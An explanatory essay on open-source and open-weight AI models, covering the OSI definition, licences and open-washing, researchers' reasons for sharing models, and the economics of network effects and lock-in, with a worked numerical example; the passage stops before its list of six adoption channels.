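# Open-source general-purpose AI and the argument from network effects

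## What is open when an AI algorithm or model is open?

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software and summarising documents, and other people can adapt them to purposes their developers never planned for. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish some or all of what they have built, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Many AI researchers favour publishing. One reason they give is that a shared tool becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it, repair it and build add-ons for it, which economists call a network effect. The developer who paid for the tool may benefit little from this, because it is hard to charge for something that everyone can download.

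Judging this argument requires knowing what a developer has shared, which is less obvious with AI than with ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software as source code, and anyone who has that code can read, alter and rebuild the program. To make a general-purpose model, developers write a training program and run it on an enormous body of text and other data. This produces a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. The weights determine how the model responds, but no one can read them line by line. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University explained in *Can Artificial Intelligence be Open Sourced?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he cannot go to line 43 and correct a model's tendency to make things up. Fixing it may mean training the model again, which costs far more than editing a line of code.

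### What a developer can share

The least a developer can publish is a paper describing an algorithm, meaning a method for training or running a system. Readers can check the reasoning and use the method in their own systems, but they still have to write the code, find the data and pay for the training, and papers often omit important details. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It quotes a researcher there who complained that "not a single paper since transformers" was replicable. (The transformer is the 2017 design behind most current language models.) This is surely an exaggeration, but the complaint is common.

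Training code is the program that produced a particular model, including its settings, so it removes much of the guesswork about how the model was made. A software library is a more general collection of ready-made parts that many projects use, and one library often builds on another. PyTorch, for instance, supplies the basic operations for building and training models. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a library for teaching people to train small language models, which seven contributors built on PyTorch and give away. A library is free to copy and a student can install one in minutes, but it does not include a trained model.

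The weights are the finished product, so anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, keep sensitive data in-house and carry on after the developer withdraws its own service. They can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on their own examples. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the cheaper fine-tuning techniques take hours on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip used for most AI computing. The largest models need far more hardware just to run. Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and needs more than two terabytes of GPU memory at full precision. That takes roughly eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to a report from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. A compressed version needs half as many.

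People with access to the training data can search it for private information, copyrighted books, or questions later used to test the model. Evaluation tools (tests and scoring scripts) let outsiders repeat a developer's measurements instead of trusting them. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

Opening a model does not give others the computing power needed to train it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. That figure covers running the final training process once and excludes the experiments used to develop it. The model is also modest compared with leading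 models, whose cost the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### One research question, three kinds of release

A university group might want to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new mathematics or only brings out what it had already learned. In this form of training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

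If the group has only the published algorithm, it can write its own version and try it on a toy system. But the method needs a model that already gets some answers right. The group would have to train that model first, which few universities could pay for.

With an open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen series, the group can start within days. It can apply the method and measure the gain, but it cannot establish what the gain means, because Alibaba has not published the training data. If that data included the test problems, the scores may rise because further training draws out memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases of this kind, in which "spurious" rewards, given whether or not an answer was right, worked as well as true ones. Such a result looks like a discovery about learning but may be an artefact of the unpublished data.

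The group can check with Olmo 3 because Ai2 released the training data, code, checkpoints, logs and evaluation tools. It can search the training text for its test problems and remove the overlap, as Ai2 did for its own reinforcement-learning experiments. It can also go back to a checkpoint from before a given stage of training, change the data and run that stage again. Other researchers already work this way. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Olmo models of several sizes at successive steps, from the base model to the finished assistant, all of which could be downloaded without Ai2's permission.

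Computing power still limits what the group can repeat, though less severely for small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announces five fully open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, the smallest of which takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints. Findings from such small models may not hold for large ones. Ai2 reports that a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points, but the largest is only about twice the size of the second largest.

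Even with a complete release, the same code and data will not normally yield identical weights because, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out, training is partly random. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the published recipe produced the published model. As a remedy, *OPEN-1B* offers a training run in which anyone can verify each operation on each piece of data.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

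The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. On 28 October 2024 it issued version 1.0 of a definition for AI. Under it, an AI system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can exercise those freedoms only if they have the materials for making changes, so the definition also lists what a developer must provide:

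- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- information about the training data, detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The same requirements apply to weights on their own. A developer who publishes only the weights has released an open-weight model, which is not open source by this standard.

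Most of the dispute is about training data. The developer must describe all of it and say where to get any that is public or for sale, but may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), defends this exemption with the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient records it could never publish. Copyright law raises a similar problem, since laws that permit training on a text often forbid redistributing it. OSI argues that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data.

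Free-software advocates were unpersuaded, and OSPO Alliance (2025) collected their reactions in a presentation. The Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its makers had to withhold personal medical data, but said using it could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training sets, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Other critics found the definition too strict. They observed that developers had made thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama models without seeing the training code, and that none of the top commercial releases met the definition.

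These critics have different kinds of modification in mind. A firm that wants a chatbot to write in its house style needs the weights and some examples, as the Llama derivatives show. The university group wanted to know why a model behaves as it does, and it could not have searched for its test problems using a description of the data, however careful. The definition grants freedoms to study and to modify, and the exemption weakens the freedom to study much more.

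Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Those that passed included Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. OSI does not certify models, and the meaning of the label remains unsettled, so in June 2026 it launched a two-year fellowship to build agreement on it (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

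### Licences and open-washing

A licence sets out what recipients may do with the parts they receive. A permissive licence lets them do nearly anything, including commercial use, as long as they keep the legal notices. Inkling uses Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that is also among the most common for ordinary software. Meta's Llama is the best-known model with a restrictive licence. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* lists that licence's main conditions: limits on commercial use above a certain number of users, a ban on using Llama to train competing models, and restrictions by geography and purpose.

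How permissive a model's licence is is a poor guide to how much the developer has shared. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but did not release their training data. The BigScience research collaboration released the weights, data and code for its BLOOM model, but under a licence that restricts how the model can be used.

Restrictions are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. There is even some doubt about what a licence for weights covers. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is basically data, with no copyrightable work in it. The foundation's OpenMDW licence, whose version 1.1 appeared in May 2026, tries to address this by granting copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together.

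Critics use "open-washing" to mean marketing a model as open source when its licence is restrictive or its maker has held back essential parts. The practice is common. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed, but he classed none of them as open-source AI. Half were open-weight, and the other half had downloadable weights under more restrictive terms.

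Disclosure of training data has also become rarer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of that fall probably reflects a change in what people download, since small models for classifying and searching text dominated the site in 2022.

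Some mislabelling looks more like carelessness than marketing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited models labelled with permissive licences and found that only 3.2% included both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights-holder. A company that builds on a model missing either may be unable to show that it complied with the licence.

Many users do not mind. Lee and colleagues found "pragmatists" on r/LocalLLaMA who valued any release they could use, alongside "purists" who wanted the term kept strict. The purists' distinction may never matter to someone who only wants to run a model at home, but it matters to a hospital or bank that reads "open source" and assumes it can audit the training data. Fully open releases exist for such organisations, and they are no longer all small. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM published models of up to 375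 billion parameters with their data, code and checkpoints, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

### From algorithms to weights

Ten years ago, the people who objected to OpenAI's early promise of openness pictured advanced AI as a clever algorithm. If it leaked, anyone who obtained it would have everything its inventors had. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the objectors, explains in the closing note to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that "we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". Scaling means making models more capable by enlarging them and spending more computing power on their training. It made the algorithm one ingredient among several, and by no means the most expensive.

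The older picture persisted into 2023. At a public event that June, Communications of the ACM reports, the first question to OpenAI's leaders was whether GPT-4 depended on a "secret sauce". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, gave an answer that didn't depend on secrecy: he thought an open model might match GPT-4 one day, but that by then the companies would have something much more powerful.

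Fears about leaks have since moved to the weights, because a thief who copied them would get the result of all that spending. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

People who download an open-weight model can sometimes improve it, if its data and code are also public and they have enough money. Alexander therefore overstates the limits when he writes that they "can use it but not improve upon it", which is his reason for finding the present situation less frightening than the one he feared in 2016. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports a gain of more than 20 points on one test of instruction-following. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the extra training would cost about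 $226,000, a twelfth of the price of the original run. Since the data and code are public, an outside group with that much money could have done the same. Alexander is right about the most capable models of the day, because a group that can afford to extend Olmo 3 would still need hundreds of millions of dollars more to train a rival to them.

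## Why do AI researchers share their algorithms and models?

In October 2007, sixteen machine-learning researchers published a joint appeal, *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007). They worked at universities, research institutes and companies such as Google, and included Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist. They complained that the field had produced many powerful algorithms but that few authors released the programs behind them. Anyone who wanted to use a method had to write the program again from the paper, which could take months and often failed because the paper left out important settings. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby had asked the journal's authors about the systems in their papers, and about a third said the systems were unavailable.

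This appeal already contains most of the reasons that researchers now give for sharing models. The main new reasons concern money and power, because few methods in 2007 needed more computing than a university could afford.

### Reproducibility and reuse

An experiment is reproducible if another group can repeat it and get the same result. Sonnenburg and colleagues argued that this should be easy in machine learning, since researchers can share an experiment's full code, but in practice it was hard. They pointed to a recent exchange in the journal in which one group could not reproduce another's results, which the original authors blamed on a difference in operating systems. Source code also lets readers look for tricks that a paper leaves out. For example, a method may beat its rivals only because someone tuned parts of the program to a particular type of machine.

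Running someone else's code is a weak check by itself, because a mistake in the code will give everyone the same wrong answer. The check is stronger when readers inspect and alter the code. Sonnenburg and colleagues expected some readers to do so and send back corrections.

They also wanted researchers to build on one another's work instead of repeating it. Their example was kernel methods, a family of techniques popular at the time. Researchers had found at least ten separate improvements to these methods, but nobody had published a test of more than three together. Some of the improvements might solve the same problem, in which case combining them would gain little. Testing this required putting them all into one program, which was probably too much work for a single researcher without a shared code base.

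The wish to reproduce results now extends to whole models. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started from the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. That list contained no community-run projects, so they added projects they already knew of, which supplied 11 of the 17 interviewees. The interviews are good evidence of the range of motives, but not of how common each one is, and they leave out developers who decided against releasing anything.

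Several of the projects began as attempts to build an open version of a closed model, and others as attempts to complete a partial release. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said its laboratory set out to reproduce R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, because DeepSeek had released the weights without the data sets or training framework.

### Credit and recruitment

Sonnenburg and colleagues thought researchers had several reasons to keep their programs to themselves. Some might not want others to see untidy code. Some might benefit from leaving a method vague, since rivals who can run it can also find its faults. The appeal tried to remove one obstacle, the lack of credit. Research institutions often judge scientists by how many other papers cite them, and machine learning had no accepted way to cite a program. One well-known method had 766 citations on Google Scholar, while the software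 for it had 78. In biology, one published description of BLAST, a program for comparing genetic sequences, had 20,540 citations.

They therefore proposed a new section of the journal for software. Authors would submit a program under a recognised open-source licence, with a short article about it. Reviewers would assess the submission, and other researchers could then cite the article like any other. Someone who helped to plan the section argued in a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), that resources follow academic recognition and citation, so citable software should attract more of them. Sonnenburg and colleagues admitted that hard evidence comparing open with proprietary software was extremely difficult to obtain, and rested their case on moral, ethical and social grounds.

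The AI-safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued in *Clopen AI* (2016) that releasing all the code for a very advanced AI system would be extremely unsafe. But she thought that releasing none would be impractical, because researchers have strong incentives to share at least some code, both to gain recognition and to let others replicate their work.

Their employers have reasons of their own. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked why a private firm would pay for research that its competitors could use, and gave several answers:

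- Doing original research keeps a firm's staff skilled and up to date with the field. Economists call this building absorptive capacity.
- Copying an idea takes time and effort, so the firm that had it first enjoys a head start even after publishing it.
- The firm may own something that the idea makes more valuable. A company that gives away a program, for example, is well placed to sell support for it.
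- Researchers want to show their skill to peers and future employers, so they prefer to work where they can publish. A firm that wants to hire the best of them has a reason to allow it.

Selling support is the only one of these benefits that clearly grows with the number of users. A firm could recruit well and keep its head start even if hardly anyone adopted its work. Bostrom doubted that the benefits would always make up for the lost profits of exclusive ownership, so firms might spend less on research if a rule or a change in norms pushed them all to share.

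The interviews by Linåker and colleagues support his point about hiring. A developer at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, said that open releases helped it recruit top people who might otherwise have gone to industry. Companies care about reputation too. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, said that if a firm has only an internal model, "no one will know how good your model is".

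In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet An Yong, translated by MR Online, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that the company lost nothing by publishing its code and papers, because technical people take pride in having others follow them. He called open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one", as translated in UTS (2025). He also thought that secrecy offered little protection, since OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed. DeepSeek still kept its team and the know-how that the team had built up. Liang added that giving work away makes a company culturally attractive, which is close to Bostrom's argument about recruitment.

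DeepSeek was also unusually free to take this view. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang's hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything and the company had no plans to raise money. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* describes a later talk to investors in which Liang also explained why open models can help businesses.

Motives are therefore hard to separate, especially inside companies. A company can widen access and serve its own interests with the same release, so a sincere statement about access does not rule out a commercial motive. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) examined the commercial incentives behind talk of "democratising AI". In one of its four studies, he classified the incentives behind 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.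 In another, he combined interviews with records of code contributions to see how companies, including direct competitors, work together on PyTorch and two other widely used libraries.

### Access and distrust of concentrated control

Some advocates regard openness as a duty, regardless of how it affects their careers. In the 1980s, David Siegel (2026), a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, had an office at MIT next to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement. Stallman told him that software contains knowledge and that nobody should lock it away. Siegel at first held the conventional view that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code.

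Some developers feel a narrower version of this duty because their work is publicly funded. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government pays for the work. Someone at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS gave the same reason for releasing the Teuken-7B model, since taxpayers funded the 800,000 GPU-hours used to train it.

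OpenAI also began with a commitment to the public. Its founding statement in December 2015 described a non-profit company that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The company would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. This commitment was loose, since it did not require anyone to publish and did not mention releasing trained models. It also depended on donors, who had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that the company had no need to generate a financial return.

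The founders also had a political reason. Bostrom quotes one of them, Elon Musk, as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. If everyone had AI powers, Musk said, no small group could have "AI superpower".

In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a Discord group for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3 but had not released the model. Stella Biderman, an EleutherAI researcher, said in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the founders thought this held back innovation, particularly research on what such models could do and where they were biased. Leahy told VentureBeat that the group's biggest influence would be to give access to people with few resources, especially academics, instead of leaving everything "locked inside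 industry labs".

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research, such as work on how a model operates internally, requires the model itself and not just its answers. It also argues that some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers cannot study them in the small ones they can afford to train. The group thought that withholding its model would achieve little, because the GPT-3 paper had already shown that anyone with enough money could build such a model. But it wrote that it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what that model might be capable of.

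EleutherAI also did its research in public, so that outsiders could watch and join in at any stage. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report that this made collaboration faster and drew in people from non-traditional backgrounds. They were describing their own organisation, but its output gives the claim some support. The group released a large training data set at the end of 2020 and then a series of models. When the last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, appeared in early 2022, no open-source language model was larger. As more large models became public, the group, by then a non-profit institute, turned from supplying models to studying them.

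LeCun's argument is mainly about control. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he compares models with newspapers because every model has biases. He therefore wants people to have a wide choice of assistants, and he thinks an open foundation model would let many groups build their own. According to The Decoder, he has also warned that regulating open-source AI would let a handful of American and Chinese companies take over AI platforms.

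Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, adds that he expects a small number of open-source platforms to dominate, as Linux does in computing infrastructure. This is consistent with his fear of concentration, because he objects to a few companies controlling the technology, and people who dislike how someone runs an open platform can copy and change it.

Some groups have more practical reasons to want control. SCB 10X wanted Thai people to be able to develop models that understood their language and culture. A developer from Masakhane, a grassroots group working on African languages, told Linåker and colleagues that others had collected many African data sets and charged African researchers to use them. Universities thought the price was too high, so the group decided to make its own data.

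### Improvement by others and the network-effects argument

Developers often hope that others will improve what they release. Sonnenburg and colleagues expected outsiders to offer corrections, and LeCun imagines people contributing to AI platforms much as they contribute to Wikipedia. This free help differs from a network effect because it benefits the developer rather than the users.

In their 2007 appeal, Sonnenburg and colleagues came close to describing a network effect. Machine-learning programs worked badly together because each had its own interfaces and ways of handling data. They thought it unlikely that a central body could set common standards. Instead, they expected standards to emerge as the makers of one toolbox incorporated or connected to others, with the outcome depending on each toolbox's popularity. If they were right, a popular toolbox tends to become more popular, because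 it sets the standard and newcomers choose it for its compatibility with other tools.

Two interviewees described something similar in recent projects. BAAI released Infinity Instruct, a data set for the later stages of training, and within three months outside developers had used it on more than 130 models. The BAAI developer was pleased that people who used the data then released their own models, and called this an "open source cycle". At AI Singapore, which builds models for South-East Asian languages, partners contributed data and then benefited from the finished model, which encouraged them to contribute again.

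Popularity also influenced which models AI Singapore chose to build on. Its developers found Google's Gemma 2 better suited to the region's languages, but they used Meta's Llama 3 as well because it worked better with the tools around it.

The most direct statement of the argument that Linåker and colleagues quote is from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He said he wanted everyone to use Llama because more users would make "the flywheel" spin and so improve the model.

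Few researchers call any of this a network effect. Linåker and colleagues use the term once, when they review earlier work on why companies support open-source software, but not among the motives they report from their own interviews, where people spoke of ecosystems, communities and pooled resources. So researchers are familiar with the idea, but the term appears mainly in the literature on business strategy.

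Much of the benefit may also not return to the original developer. Linåker and colleagues found that most collaboration after a release is indirect, meaning that people adapt the model without working with the team that made it. That team can gain from the improvements only if the people adapting the model publish them and someone on the team notices.

### What leading laboratories publish now

In 2017 Bostrom could still write that most leading AI developers were highly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted their papers online, sometimes with source code. Each company had also released software for building machine-learning systems.

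The most capable models are now an exception to the practice of sharing. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. A developer at Ai2, which publishes nearly everything about its own models, told Linåker and colleagues that other organisations treat their training methods as "a very closely guarded secret". The developer said that informal conversations with these organisations were fairly easy to arrange, but formal collaboration was much harder.

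As of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish full recipes for their most capable models. DeepSeek publishes papers and weights but keeps its training data private, and Alibaba does the same with Qwen. Complete releases come mostly from research institutes such as Ai2, EleutherAI and IFM in Abu Dhabi.

Researchers still want credit and reproducible results, so the change probably has more to do with what their employers could lose. A university group that released a program in 2007 risked helping a rival group, as Sonnenburg and colleagues acknowledged, whereas a company that sells access to an expensive model risks losing its income by releasing it. OpenAI assumed it would not need income when it made its 2015 promise.

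Weights have become much easier to obtain over the same period. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after long opposing such releases, and by September Hugging Face hosted almost two million models. Since people can use and adapt a model with its weights alone, a developer can seek wide adoption while keeping its methods secret.

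## What is a network effect, and how could openness create one?

The telephone is a simple example of a network effect, because it is useless to its first owner and becomes more useful each time someone else gets one. It is less obvious how more users would improve an AI model, as Mark Zuckerberg expected with Llama, or whether competing models would benefit too.

### Direct and indirect effects

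Much of the theory goes back to *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985). A direct network effect occurs when users benefit from each other's presence, as telephone callers do. An indirect one works through complements, products that make another product more valuable. People choosing a personal computer in 1985 cared how many others owned the same type, because software firms wrote more programs for popular machines. Katz and Shapiro also pointed to after-sales service, noting that foreign carmakers at first struggled to sell cars because buyers knew these brands had fewer and less experienced repair shops.

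Two people who run the same language model rarely communicate through it, so AI models have little direct network effect. Researchers come closest to a direct effect, because a group that tests a new training method on a widely used model can compare its results with other groups' results. Indirect effects are more plausible. For example, the tools around Llama 3 influenced AI Singapore's choice of model.

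The size of a network depends on compatibility, or whether different firms' products work together. In Katz and Shapiro's example, any record would play on any brand of stereo, so record companies cared about the total number of stereos. But quadraphonic records played only on machines with the matching technology, so each technology had its own smaller network.

### Economies of scale, usage data and spillovers

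Other benefits of popularity are easy to mistake for network effects. It helps to ask what would happen to one remaining user if everyone else stopped using the product tomorrow. A telephone would become worthless immediately, while a computer would gradually get fewer new programs.

Economies of scale reduce the cost of each unit as output grows. Training Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, which is $2,750 per user with a thousand users and $2.75 with a million, but the model answers questions equally well either way. Katz and Shapiro called network effects "demand-side economies of scale" because, like ordinary economies of scale, these effects can leave a market with few producers. But high fixed costs limit how many firms a market can support, whereas in Katz and Shapiro's economic model any number of firms can survive if customers expect them to.

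A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also train its next model on people's conversations. More users then lead to a better product, but the improvement would remain if those users left, and only a company with access to the data can make it. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines send no conversations back to the developer, so openness can reduce how much the developer learns from usage even as it increases the number of users.

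Spillovers are benefits that others, including rivals, receive without paying. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 would have helped Ant Group's laboratory even if nobody else had used the model.

### How much is a larger network worth?

A popular but very generous rule of thumb, proposed by Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, is that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. Metcalfe recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* that he put the idea on a slide around 1980 to promote Ethernet.

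Metcalfe's rule overstates the value of a network because it treats every connection as equally useful, but most people want to reach only a few of the others. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, proposed that value grows like *n* log(*n*) instead. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) reports an example in which two networks of 1,048,576 members each merge. That number is 2 to the 20th power, so its base-2 logarithm is 20, and doubling the membership raises the logarithm to 21. Under the *n* log(*n*) rule, the merger therefore adds 5% to the total value, whereas under Metcalfe's rule it would add 100%.

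Metcalfe accepted that his rule might be optimistic for very large networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks*. The rule is even less suitable for AI models, because their users mostly do not communicate through them. Katz and Shapiro assumed, more cautiously, that each new user adds less value than the one before, until the addition is almost nothing. If that is right, a tool with a million users may have only a small advantage over one with half as many.

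### A worked example

Suppose people can choose between two software tools for building AI systems. Each person's payoff is the tool's quality plus *k* times the share of people who use it, so *k* measures the strength of the network effect. Everyone currently uses tool A, which has a quality of 10. Tool B arrived later and has a quality of 12.

If *k* is 5, a person who stays on A gets 10 + 5 = 15. A person who moves alone gets only 12, because B has almost no other users. Nobody moves, although everyone would get 17 if they all moved together, a situation economists call lock-in.

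B can still win if enough people try it. When a share *s* of users is on B, B gives each of them 12 + 5*s*, while A gives 10 + 5(1 − *s*). B is the better choice when 10*s* is greater than 3, or when its share is above 30%. Each further person who moves then makes B more attractive to the rest, and B takes over. Below 30%, people who have tried B do better by going back to A.

A weaker network effect removes the problem. When *k* is 1, a user gets 11 by staying on A and 12 by moving alone, so users move one by one. Making the tools compatible also removes it, because users of either tool then benefit from the whole network.

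| Payoff to one user | *k* = 5, incompatible | *k* = 1, incompatible | *k* = 5, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on A with everyone else | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Moves to B alone | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Is on B with everyone else | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Outcome | All stay on A | All move, one by one | All move at once |

For this difference in quality, the threshold is 1/2 − 1/*k*. Lock-in therefore requires *k* to be greater than 2, and B never needs more than half of the users to win. Switching costs, such as the work of rewriting old code, raise the threshold. When *k* is 5, a cost of 1 per person would raise it from 30% to 40%. Even with no network effect, a cost above 2 would keep everyone on A, so people who stay with an old tool may just be avoiding the trouble of moving.

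The move also takes time, and the first people to make it lose the most. B's first user drops from 15 to 12, and at the 30% threshold everyone gets 13.5, still less than the 15 they started with. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that this can hold back a new standard, which they called excess inertia. They also described the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a market adopts a new standard too readily and strands the people who depend on the old one. A company that could not leave A would see its payoff fall from 15 to 10 as the others left.

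### How small events lead to lock-in

The example starts with everyone using the worse tool. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a market could reach that point by chance. He later published the work as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they all value a technology more when more people have already chosen it. Each user picks whichever is better for them on arrival and never switches.

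Suppose that each user values their favourite of two technologies 2 points more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. At first, people choose according to their own preferences. Once one technology leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer the other choose the leader, and from then on its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one of the two must eventually take the market, but that knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to predict which. With these numbers, a technology that gets ten users ahead has about a three in four chance of winning.

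Arthur thought something like this might have happened to the steam car. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Steam might have done as well or better with equal development, though he advised caution about such engineering claims.

Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone, with no patents or trade secrets. Lock-in therefore does not require an owner, and making a tool open does not prevent it. Users of an open tool are safer from price rises, but they can still miss out on a better tool. But Arthur also assumed that users never switch, which is more realistic for factory machinery than for software. He also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off.

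### Who keeps the benefit?

When A and B are compatible, A gives each user 15 points and B gives 17, whatever everyone else does, so the whole market moves to B. Compatibility also helps if users begin evenly split between the two tools, because each user gains 2.5 points from access to the other half of the network.

As long as the tools are incompatible and B is free, A's owner can charge up to 3 points before any user would do better by switching to B on their own. Once the tools are compatible, A loses its users even if it is free. B's owner can then charge up to 2 points, the difference in quality. But if B's licence allows anyone to host it and sell access, competition will push the price down towards the cost of hosting, and users will keep nearly all of the benefit.

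Katz and Shapiro reached a similar result for markets with many firms. In their model, a customer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's value to that customer without a network and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network of *y* users. If *n* firms sell compatible products, each firm's margin is 1/(*n* + 1) of the most any customer would pay above cost. The margin is therefore half of that amount with one firm and a tenth with nine. Total sales are higher when all products are compatible than when only some are, but the margin approaches zero as more firms join.

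An open release can enlarge a network because people can join cheaply and build add-ons without asking permission. But the same freedom lets rivals make their own products compatible or copy the original, so users can enjoy the network's benefit whichever product they choose. This is the main difficulty with using network effects to argue that openness benefits developers. Katz and Shapiro noted in a footnote that a firm may not invest in building a network if it cannot profit from the network's size, and compared this to the problem that patents address.

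They also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, whereas small firms tend to favour it.

Openness does not guarantee compatibility, however, and closed products can be compatible too. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's machines. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe four ways to achieve it:

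- users converge on one product through their separate choices
- firms negotiate a standard in a formal body
- the market follows a leader
- someone builds a converter, or people use several products at once.

An open licence helps most with converters, because anyone can read the code or inspect the weights and write one without the developer's permission.

A developer may still gain something by opening its system. Customers may refuse to join if they fear a price rise once they are locked in. According to Living Economics, which quotes a 1994 article by Katz and Shapiro, the owner of a new system can reassure them by letting independent firms supply its complements, which indirectly commits the owner to competitive prices later.

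An open tool also needs someone to pay for its early growth. In a follow-up article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Katz and Shapiro found that when only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one may win even if it is inferior. So a community project with no company behind it could lose to a worse product.

### Channels through which adoption could help

Adoption could make an open algorithm or model more useful in at least six ways, and some of them favour the original product more than others:

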